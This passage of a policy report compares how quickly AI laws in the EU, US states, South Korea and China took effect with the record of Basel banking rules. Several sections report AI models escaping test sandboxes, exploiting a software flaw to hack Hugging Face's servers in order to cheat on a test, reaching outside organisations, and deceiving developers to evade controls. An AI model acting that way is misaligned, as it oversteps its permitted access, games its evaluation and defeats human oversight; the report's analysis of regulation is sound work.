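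Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. In its new policy, it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to publish regular reports on risk. It still promises to delay development, but only if it is ahead of its rivals and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

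Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that tests had not shown as clearly as it had hoped whether a model was dangerous, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards without government help. It had also hoped its policy would encourage regulation, but regulation had been slow to come. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going.

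Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. A more basic objection is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to drop it. OpenAI's framework has already, since April 2025, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

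Kaplan's argument is close to the EU's reason for postponing the market-risk rules. Japan, Canada and Switzerland went ahead with those rules, but their banks were following a law. Anthropic had only its own policy, which it could rewrite. Its decision suggests that voluntary commitments work poorly as a stopgap when a law takes years to arrive.

### Which duties firms meet early

Banks met capital standards early because the people who fund them wanted it, their capital ratios were public, and supervisors could punish a bank that lagged. AI companies face weaker versions of these pressures. Business customers may ask about security, and researchers publish comparisons of safety policies. But investors have mostly paid for better models and faster growth, no credit rating depends on a model's safety tests, and the AI Office has had its powers only since August 2026.

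On this evidence, AI companies are likely to take on some duties before they have to, such as publishing a framework, running tests they already need for themselves, and adding safeguards that do not delay a release by much. They are unlikely to take on early any duty that would let a competitor get ahead, and the clearest example is a duty to stop training. They will probably put off work that is useful only for compliance, such as building a reporting system, until there is a firm date.

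The legal date still matters when firms move early, because they can move back. Alvarez & Marsal's *Bank Deregulation Primer* (2026) estimates that American banks' capital requirements fell by one percentage point in October 2025 and that the banks had used about two thirds of that cut by the first quarter of 2026.

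## How long AI rules have taken so far

Governments have regulated general AI systems only since about 2023, so the record is short and several of the intervals have not ended yet. The table measures the main AI laws in the same way as the banking rules, except that the first column replaces the agreement lag and the enactment lag with a single interval, from the first formal draft or bill to the final law. This is because the EU's AI Act, like the GDPR, is both an agreed international text and a law, while the other laws did not start from an international text.

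| Rule | First proposal to final law | Notice period | Phase-in | Enforcement lag | Slippage at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: prohibited practices | 38 months | 8 months | None | At least 18 months | None |
| EU: general-purpose AI models | 38 months | 14 months | 24 months, for older models | 13 months to the first formal requests | None |
| EU: high-risk systems, stand-alone | 38 months | 42 months (26 planned) | None for new systems | Not yet applied | 16 months |
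| EU: high-risk systems in products | 38 months | 50 months (38 planned) | None for new systems | Not yet applied | 12 months |
| EU: "nudification" ban | 3 months | 5 months | None | Applied since 2 December 2026 | None |
| Colorado: 2024 AI law | 5 weeks | 20 months planned | None | Never applied | Postponed 5 months, then replaced |
| California: SB 53 | 9 months | 3 months | None | Not established | None |
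| New York: RAISE Act | 9 months | 12 months | None | Applies from January 2027 | None so far |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | No single first bill | 12 months | None | Fines suspended for at least a year | None |
| China: generative AI measures | 3 months | 5 weeks | None | Not established | None |
| China: labelling of AI content | 6 months | 6 months | None | Not established | None |

The first column leaves out any years in which officials knew of a problem but had not yet drafted anything. This makes AI rules look faster than the Basel rules that were timed from a crisis. The notice periods are easier to compare, and they range from five weeks to more than four years.

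### The EU AI Act, duty by duty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 13 June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions start to apply on different dates, so how long it took depends on which date is used as the endpoint.

The AI Act's prohibitions applied first, from 2 February 2025, less than eight months after adoption. They cover practices such as manipulating people in harmful ways or scoring them unfairly on their behaviour. Enforcement of the prohibitions began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so for eighteen months firms had a duty to comply but faced little enforcement.

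The duties for general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025. Every provider has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from cyberattacks and from AI acting outside human control.

The year 2021 is a questionable starting date for these duties. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The duties took 32 months from that release to apply and 44 months to become enforceable. Already having a bill under negotiation probably helped, since legislators could add the new rules to it.

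The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year after providers' duties took effect. In the meantime, it relied on what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers explained their practices and the Office suggested improvements. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even through the already compulsory summary of training data, while smaller ones had been more forthcoming.

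The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not bind until 2 August 2026, almost 26 months after adoption, because no authority could act on a breach before then. The GDPR took 25 months. The AI Act's staggered dates made these duties look faster than the GDPR, but companies had about as long under both laws before anyone could punish them.

Providers have even longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This extension is like the exemption for old contracts in the derivatives margin rules, but it should matter less because companies replace their leading models every few months, and each new model falls under the rules immediately.

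### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler notes that providers of the most capable models also received questions about their extra duties.

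Two incidents from July soon drew much of the attention. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models did this to cheat on the test they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

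The Commission sent both companies further questions in the autumn, asking how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it was preparing to open one into each company in December or January.

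It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the two incidents, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and both incidents took place during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. If the companies contest that reading, the first big case under the Act will also have to settle the Act's scope, which usually takes longer than applying a rule whose scope is clear.

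Whether the enforcement lag is over depends on what counts as a formal action. An information request could count, because the AI Office can fine a company for ignoring it or giving false answers. In that case, the lag was nearly 13 months from the start of the duties. But the GDPR's 42-day lag ended with an enforcement notice, which ordered a company to change what it did with data. No comparable order under the general-purpose rules had become public by 6 December 2026. Measured like the GDPR, the lag was over 16 months by then and had not ended, and four of those months came after the AI Office had its powers.

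A fine could take much longer. In October the Commission still had only a draft of the AI Office's procedural rules (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, the Office would have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### High-risk systems and the missing standards

The Act's longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education, border control and essential services, and others are part of products such as lifts and toys. Providers of these systems need, among other things, a process for managing risks, good data, and a way for people to oversee the system. Stand-alone systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, and those in products a year later.

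The Act requires systems to be "accurate" but relies on technical standards to specify what engineers should measure. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the matching duties. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Companies then faced duties with no agreed tests and had little time left to build anything.

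On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the first version, the duties would start once the standards and other support were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. Parliament preferred fixed dates because companies could plan for them, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

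With fixed dates, companies now know when to be ready, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to start without them or pass another postponement. Under the trigger, late standards would have delayed the start automatically. The standards bodies, where industry experts do much of the drafting, could therefore have delayed the law until the final deadline by working slowly.

The postponement was fast. Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Legislators had also adopted Solvency II before its technical details existed, then postponed it weeks before it was due to apply.

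The official reason for the delay, repeated in the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), was that standards were late, but this was probably not the only reason. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the amendments, told entrepreneurs, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" (quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*). The law also made changes that late standards alone would not have required. It removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and extended some small-business exemptions to larger companies.

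The technical guidance for the general-purpose rules was also late. The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, three weeks before the duties applied. Some European companies asked for a pause, as they did for the high-risk rules, but the start date held. It helped that the code was only ten weeks late, that a few dozen providers needed it rather than thousands, and that nobody could be fined for another year.

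### The ban on "nudification" apps

The law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* traces the ban to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users had it undress people in photographs. Members of the European Parliament proposed the ban in March 2026, and it has applied since 2 December, roughly eight months later (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

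The same law gave one group of companies five months to comply and another group sixteen months on top of the time it already had. Because the same legislators set both deadlines, common explanations such as a slow parliament or a change of government can't account for the difference. The two groups had different duties. A company whose only product is a nudification app can comply with the ban by switching the app off. Complying is a little harder for a company with a general image generator, which may stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards against nudified images, but those safeguards don't have to wait for a European standard.

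The ban also moved quickly because it was attached to amendments that had to become law before 2 August 2026 for the postponement to be of any use. A separate bill might have taken years. The ban is evidence that the EU can regulate AI in eight months, but in this case a bill was already on its way and almost nobody defended the practice in public.

### Authorities without enough people

The EU's AI rules need national authorities to enforce them, and most member states were late to appoint theirs. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise most AI systems. Only seven had appointed a regulator soon after the deadline, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone*, and the board on which the member states sit postponed a meeting from September to October because of the delay. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's list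 of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states by March 2026.

In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had named both of the required authorities. Twelve had done so in part or had a law pending, and six had named neither. These counts measure slightly different things, but all put about two thirds of the member states behind schedule ten months after the deadline. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission can take a late country to court, though a court case would also take time.

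The table doesn't show this slippage because the duties themselves applied on time. The slippage matters to anyone in a country without an authority who wants to complain about a banned system. The delay to the high-risk duties has made it less serious, since those duties would have depended most on the national authorities.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself, so it does not have to wait for member states, but it is short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan. Regulators assigned more than four times as many people to the American stress tests of 2009, which covered 19 banks. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office also has an expert panel and can hire contractors, but the companies it supervises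 have thousands of engineers.

### Colorado: a law that never applied

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad AI law. Legislators introduced the bill in April 2024 and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, five weeks later. The law required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to apply from 1 February 2026.

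Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Technology companies and employers also wanted changes. In August 2025 legislators met in a special session, failed to agree on a new version, and delayed the start until 30 June 2026. That December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws which singled out Colorado's. The state replaced the law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect.

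Colorado's 2024 AI law never bound anyone, although the state would look like one of the fastest regulators in the world if judged only by the date of signing. The law had passed in a hurry, and its notice period of more than 20 months gave companies time to prepare but also gave opponents two more legislative sessions in which to undo it. The American agencies that dropped the 2023 Basel proposal only had to withdraw a draft, but Colorado shows that even a final law can be undone before it applies.

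### California, New York and Illinois

California passed its law on the second attempt. The first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, to hire outside auditors, and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The nine months in the table run from the introduction of SB 53 to its signing. The total is almost twenty months if counted from the introduction of SB 1047.

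SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, to publish a report with each new model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Three months' notice was enough because most of the companies it covers had already published their own frameworks.

The start of enforcement is harder to date. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and any inquiry would probably begin in private. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its own framework. OpenAI disputed this. Even a well-founded allegation from an outside group doesn't end the enforcement lag.

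SB 53 had been in force for seven months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, the best-known loss-of-control incident to date, but OpenAI probably had no obligation to report it to the state. Under the law, the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

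New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. The state put the new oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Building on an existing regulator saved time in the financial crisis, but bank examiners have no particular experience of testing AI models.

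In Illinois, as in the EU, a prohibition took effect faster than other AI rules. The state's law on AI in employment, signed in August 2024, gave employers until January 2026 to comply. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional, and the ban took effect as soon as the governor signed it.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, merging 19 separate bills. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect a year later, on schedule. The government then said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. This resembles the EU's year without enforcement powers, except that the Korean authority has the power to fine and has promised not to use it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), so a large company would lose little even without the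 grace period.

China has been quickest. The Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, published draft rules on public generative AI services on 11 April 2023, four and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules applied from 15 August. China's later rules on labelling AI-generated content took almost a year to apply, from the first draft in September 2024 to 1 September 2025. Half of that time was for consultation and half was notice before the rules applied.

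China's regulator could issue both sets of rules itself under existing cybersecurity and data laws, which makes them more like the SEC's short-selling ban than the AI Act. China also had no elected legislature to delay the process and much less public lobbying, so its timetable is a poor guide to how quickly a democracy could act with the same powers.

### International agreements

The closest AI equivalent to a Basel text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Negotiations began in April 2022, and ministers adopted the text 25 months later, in May 2024. The Basel Committee took about as long to agree on Basel III after Lehman's failure. Ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the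 day it opened for signature.

The convention becomes binding only after five parties, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it as well as signed it. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months. Even if five had ratified it on the day it opened for signature, it could not have applied before January 2025. A year after it opened, it still did not have enough ratifications, so the interval from agreed text to binding treaty is at least sixteen months. The first enforcement against a company would come later still, under whatever law each country passes.

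Each country that joins the convention must apply it to public authorities, but can choose whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or deal with the risks in some other way. A country could therefore ratify it promptly without imposing any new duties on AI developers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, sets a much faster schedule. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The first deadline falls three months after signing, which is as quick as SB 53.

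The accord is voluntary, so it does not bind. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, the government can complain and newspapers can report it. The accord's dates make it easy to see whether a company has kept its word, but they do not belong in an estimate of how long enforceable rules take. Neither does the UN secretary-general's November call for a global framework within a year.

Agreement on anything stronger may be slow. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections. Even Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who saw an opening for talks with the new Congress, said it would take time.

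### What separates the fast rules from the slow ones

The kind of duty a rule imposes explains more about how long it took to take effect than anything else in this record. Prohibitions and duties to publish took effect within days or months, while duties to build something new took years. Finance had the same split between the short-selling bans and the 2017 Basel package. The split also appears within single jurisdictions, in the EU's amending law and in Illinois, so it is not just a difference between faster and slower countries.

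Dependence on standards that have not yet been written comes second. It is the official cause of the longest delay in the table, and none of the rules that started on time had to wait for comparable standards. The duties for general-purpose AI came closest to needing them, but the EU used a code of practice that independent experts could write in less than a year. A code might not work for lifts and medical devices, whose manufacturers already have to satisfy detailed product laws.

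The number of firms a rule covers seems to affect its speed less than expected. SB 53 took effect quickly and covers only a handful of developers, which fits the idea that small groups are easier to regulate. But the nudification ban and the Chinese labelling rules were also quick, and they cover far more companies. Small numbers probably help most when the authority has to examine each firm individually, as the AI Office will.

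The table has eleven rows, four of them from one law and several still unfinished, so these are only rough patterns. The explanations also overlap. Rules for many firms often need standards because the authority can't talk to every firm, and rules for a few large developers are often duties to publish because those were the duties the developers would accept.

### Whether speed cost content

Comparing versions of the same rule is the clearest way to tell whether it was weakened, and in California, New York and China, the version that took effect was weaker than the first. California dropped the audits and limits on release in SB 1047 before it enacted a law. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million in the legislature's version to $1 million in the governor's. China's 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, but the final rules call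 for providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate, and they exempt systems that are not open to the public.

Slow rules also lost content. The high-risk part of the AI Act is the slowest in the table, and the law that postponed it also narrowed it. The American version of the 2017 Basel package became much weaker while banks waited. Both cases count against the idea that delay protects strong rules. Colorado quickly passed an ambitious law with a long notice period, then lost the whole law.

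The nudification ban is the best example of a rule that was both fast and strict. It prohibits a practice outright across the EU and took about eight months. But the practice is narrow and had few defenders. Nobody has yet passed an equally strict rule that quickly against something the largest AI companies want to do.

How strict the most important duties are for those companies depends partly on enforcement. According to an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the Act's most demanding obligations for general-purpose models rest on the providers' own declarations. The letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to check them. A strict duty to assess catastrophic risk can be weak in practice if the authority has to take the company's word for the result. The AI Office can request access to a model and test it, but with 36 evaluators it will have to choose which claims to check.

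## Whether the banking record carries over to AI

Basel standards have often taken years to become enforceable law, and the EU's rules for high-risk AI have slipped in a similar way. The case for using one field to predict the other has four steps:

1. Countries would agree on an international AI rule centrally and enact it nationally, as they do with a Basel standard.
2. The causes of delay in banking are also present in AI.
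3. Nothing about AI shortens the delay by a comparable amount.
4. So AI rules should take about as long as banking rules.

Even if the first three statements are true, they only make the fourth likely. The third rules out reasons for AI rules to take less time to bind but doesn't cover reasons for them to take longer, so the argument supports "at least as long" better than "about as long".

### From agreement to national law

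Mehta deliberately follows the Basel model. Governments would agree on common standards for AI developers, and a body in each jurisdiction, such as the EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute, would apply them. Because each jurisdiction would enact the standards itself, its rules could differ from those elsewhere. Central Banking's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, a page of news on the Committee, reports that Barr criticised "downward deviations" in the American version of Basel III, while Bowman rejected "blind adherence" to global standards.

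An AI rule might not need the international stage. Most of the leading developers are American, so one federal law could bind them. Companies could also bind themselves by contract, which is how bank supervision began in the United States, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house. It inspected any member facing worrying rumours, published the results, and could suspend or expel a bank that failed the inspection. The paper proposes a similar start for AI, with a contract that lets an outside supervisor halt a large training run or a release.

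Either route could be quicker than a Basel-style agreement, but neither would cover every important developer. As Rosenbacke and colleagues concede, a contract binds only those who sign it, and a company that faces a costly stop can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. An American law would not bind a laboratory that operates only in China. Many people in the industry share Anthropic's view that democracies must lead in AI, so they will resist a rule that slows only their own side.

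The comparison with Basel therefore fits a rule meant to cover both the United States and China. State laws such as California's SB 53, which took nine months from introduction to signature, are better evidence of how long a rule would take if it only had to cover American companies.

### Which causes of delay AI shares

Unfinished technical standards, lobbying and waiting for rivals to act have delayed both AI and banking rules. Changes of government have also delayed both. Mehta points out that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and replaced it with a deregulatory one, and that in 2025 the administration redirected the federal body that tests AI models towards standards and innovation.

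But the longest planned delay in banking, Basel III's eight-year timetable, was that long mainly because banks build up capital from profits. AI companies don't need to save for years before they can comply, so their duties can start much faster. The Decoder reports that under rules Anthropic has proposed for the United States, developers would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and publish a risk report at least every six months.

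This difference mostly affects the phase-in, which starts when a rule first binds. The largest American banks had to meet Basel III's first minimums in January 2014, just over three years after the Basel Committee published the text, and that wait would have been the same without a phase-in. The nine years that American agencies have spent on the 2017 package also came before any bank had a duty under it. Without a phase-in, an AI rule would reach full strength sooner, but its first duties would not necessarily take effect any earlier.

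The cost of capital did affect the earlier stages indirectly, by giving banks a reason to lobby. AI companies also have large financial commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A company with such commitments would lose heavily from a limit on training, but it has much less reason to fight a duty to report incidents.

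### Reasons to expect AI rules sooner

A handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could deal with each one individually, but just as many governments would still have to agree on international rules. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, a 2023 INSEAD Knowledge article on what AI regulators can learn from finance, warns that power is more concentrated in AI than in banking and that regulators understand the technology less well than bank supervisors understand banks. It therefore recommends closer collaboration with the companies. If regulators need a few companies' help to write a rule, those companies are in a good position to slow it down.

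AI companies also have no thirty-year loans to unwind, and they replace their models so often that a rule for new ones soon covers most of what people use. The exception is a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, because nobody can recall the copies. A new rule could apply to companies that offer such a model as a service, but it would do little about a copy on someone's own computer.

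Public alarm is a better reason to expect AI rules to come quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve quickly called in the heads of large banks, the Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*.

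Authorities in all three countries used their existing relationships with banks to ask about the banks' defences. They did not supervise the company that made the model. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said there was no framework "to actually mind those things", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Financial Officials Sound Alarm About Anthropic's Banking Risk*. Some officials also doubted that countries would easily coordinate a response.

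Alarm rose again in September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. The White House Accord followed the same month, and the White House also took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Neither puts a legal duty on developers. In finance, the alarm of 2008 led to an agreed text within 27 months of Lehman's failure, but the American rules took another two and a half years.

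AI might speed up the work by reading and summarising documents. A bank examination can occupy a team of up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), and much of that time goes on requesting documents and working out what they mean. But so far supervisors have adopted AI more slowly than the firms they oversee, which S&P Global attributes partly to limits on data, talent and resources. Companies and their lobbyists can also use AI to write longer objections.

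Faster drafting would also have done little about the American fight over the 2017 Basel package, because it would not have settled the disagreement on the FDIC's board or changed the election date.

Of these reasons, only alarm is known to have shortened an international negotiation by years. The others mainly help once a law exists and an authority has to apply it to particular companies.

### Reasons to expect them later

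#### No settled measure of risk

Bank regulators can write "8% of risk-weighted assets" into a rule and check it against audited accounts. AI has no equivalent. Mehta proposes several measures to fill the gap, including one for how thoroughly experts have tried to make a model misbehave. It multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access

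Access counts as 1.0 for a tester who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for one who can only send it questions. If fully independent testers spend 500 hours on a model, the score is 500 with access to the internals and 100 without it. Raising the lower weight to 0.4 would double the second score to 200 without any more testing. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, and negotiators would have to argue over each one.

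Past losses gave bank regulators some basis for settling such arguments. INSEAD Knowledge notes that AI regulators have no comparable history of crises. Mehta adds that AI has no accounting identity to audit and no market in which a laboratory's trading partners constantly reassess its risk.

Basel I had only five risk weights, which shows that a first rule can work with a crude measure. For AI, the obvious one is the amount of computing power used to train a model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposal starts with that measure but calls for the thresholds to be reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced with tests of ability, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. The lack of a good measure is therefore more likely to delay a strict rule than a first one. It also makes revision likely, as it has for banks' cryptoassets. The Basel Committee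 (2026) agreed a standard for them in December 2022 and was already reviewing parts of it in February 2026.

#### No established club of supervisors

The Basel Committee had been meeting for thirteen years when it agreed on the first capital accord. AI officials may not need that long, because the Committee did not spend all those years on capital. But its members were central banks and supervisors, many of which had powers over banks at home. The American body that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot require companies to report incidents and has no enforcement powers, as Mehta points out. Its officials could therefore help write a standard but could not commit to imposing it.

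The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, which published its first brief on a specific incident in September 2026. The panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, but its members are not regulators who can write rules in their own countries.

#### Rivalry and verification

Rivals can sometimes agree on common rules. American officials wanted the 1988 accord partly because they thought Japanese banks had an unfair advantage from holding less capital. A common minimum for capital would reduce that advantage, and each country could check on the others to some extent through banks' accounts and inspections. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a harder case, the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

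An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same problem of checking compliance, and a training run is easier to hide than a missile base. Amodei treats verification as a serious obstacle to global coordination. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he supports safety talks with China but wants the United States to keep its export controls. Keeping them could strengthen the American position in negotiations, but it also gives China a reason to doubt that the aim is safety. Japan had more to gain from joining the banking agreement in 1987, because it was an ally whose banks wanted to do business in New York and London.

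#### Secrecy about the strongest models

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and most existing rules take effect only at release, so officials may learn of a danger late. Even people inside a company can fail to recognise a danger at first. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised internet traffic from its AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

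The five intervals used to measure banking rules would not capture this delay. The agreement lag starts when officials recognise a problem, so it excludes any months in which only a company knows about it, or nobody does. The measured lag could therefore be short even if the danger was much older.

### Borrowing bank supervision instead of Basel

Some authors think governments should supervise AI companies the way regulators supervise individual banks, and worry less about agreeing on detailed international standards first. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. At first they would mostly spread good practice between companies. If they found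 a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

This approach could avoid a main cause of delay in the EU, where the high-risk duties depended on standards that did not exist. Under Wills's scheme, supervisors would use their judgement as they learned more, so legislators would not have to define a safe model in advance. Supervisors could also examine unreleased models. Wills accepts that they might make arbitrary decisions, defer too much to an industry that pays much higher salaries, or attract hackers because of the secrets they hold.

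Amodei also cites bank supervision as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to the plan in September 2026, and the evaluators had started work by November.

Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the comparison leaves out the most important part of bank supervision, the power to intervene. Examiners at a large bank can order it to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. The proposed evaluators could only investigate and report, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which draws on a CNBC story. Hill said that if the company chooses the evaluators and can ignore them, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without the government's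 help.

Her objection also explains why the evaluators arrived so quickly. Anthropic could let them in without a new law because it kept the final decision. Supervisors who can overrule a company need legal powers, and creating those powers is often the slow part. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that legislation "moves very slowly". Wills's scheme would not speed up the first law, but it would save time on later duties, just as the SEC could ban short selling overnight because Congress had given it emergency powers in 1990.

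A financial regulator with the right powers can act in hours, as the short-selling bans show. INSEAD Knowledge underestimates this speed when it puts financial authorities' quickest response at 30 days, the period a bank must be able to survive under Basel's liquidity rule. It says AI would need a response within one day.

Supervisors may not use their powers in time. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) takes up this problem after the American bank failures of 2023. First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature became the second, third and fourth largest banks ever to fail in the United States, before adjusting for inflation. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

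Hesitation could do more harm in AI than in banking. When a bank runs short of cash, a central bank can lend to it while officials decide what to do. Mehta notes that nobody has a comparable tool for a misaligned AI system that has already spread. Bank supervision is still the most useful part of the comparison for a government that wants to act early, provided the government copies supervisors' legal powers as well as their on-site presence.

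### Early failures and the 2024 case study

The 2024 case study of the Basel accords advises against relying on standards to delay AI, because reaching consensus takes so long. It also expresses little enthusiasm for pushing for a Basel-like agreement before there is more consensus on the risks. It labels these lessons for AI as speculative.

The advice is sound, but the time needed to reach consensus is only part of the reason. The long American delay over the 2017 package came during national enactment, after the Basel Committee had reached agreement. Anyone hoping to use an international standard to slow AI development would have to allow time for both agreement and enactment, and for companies to keep training models throughout.

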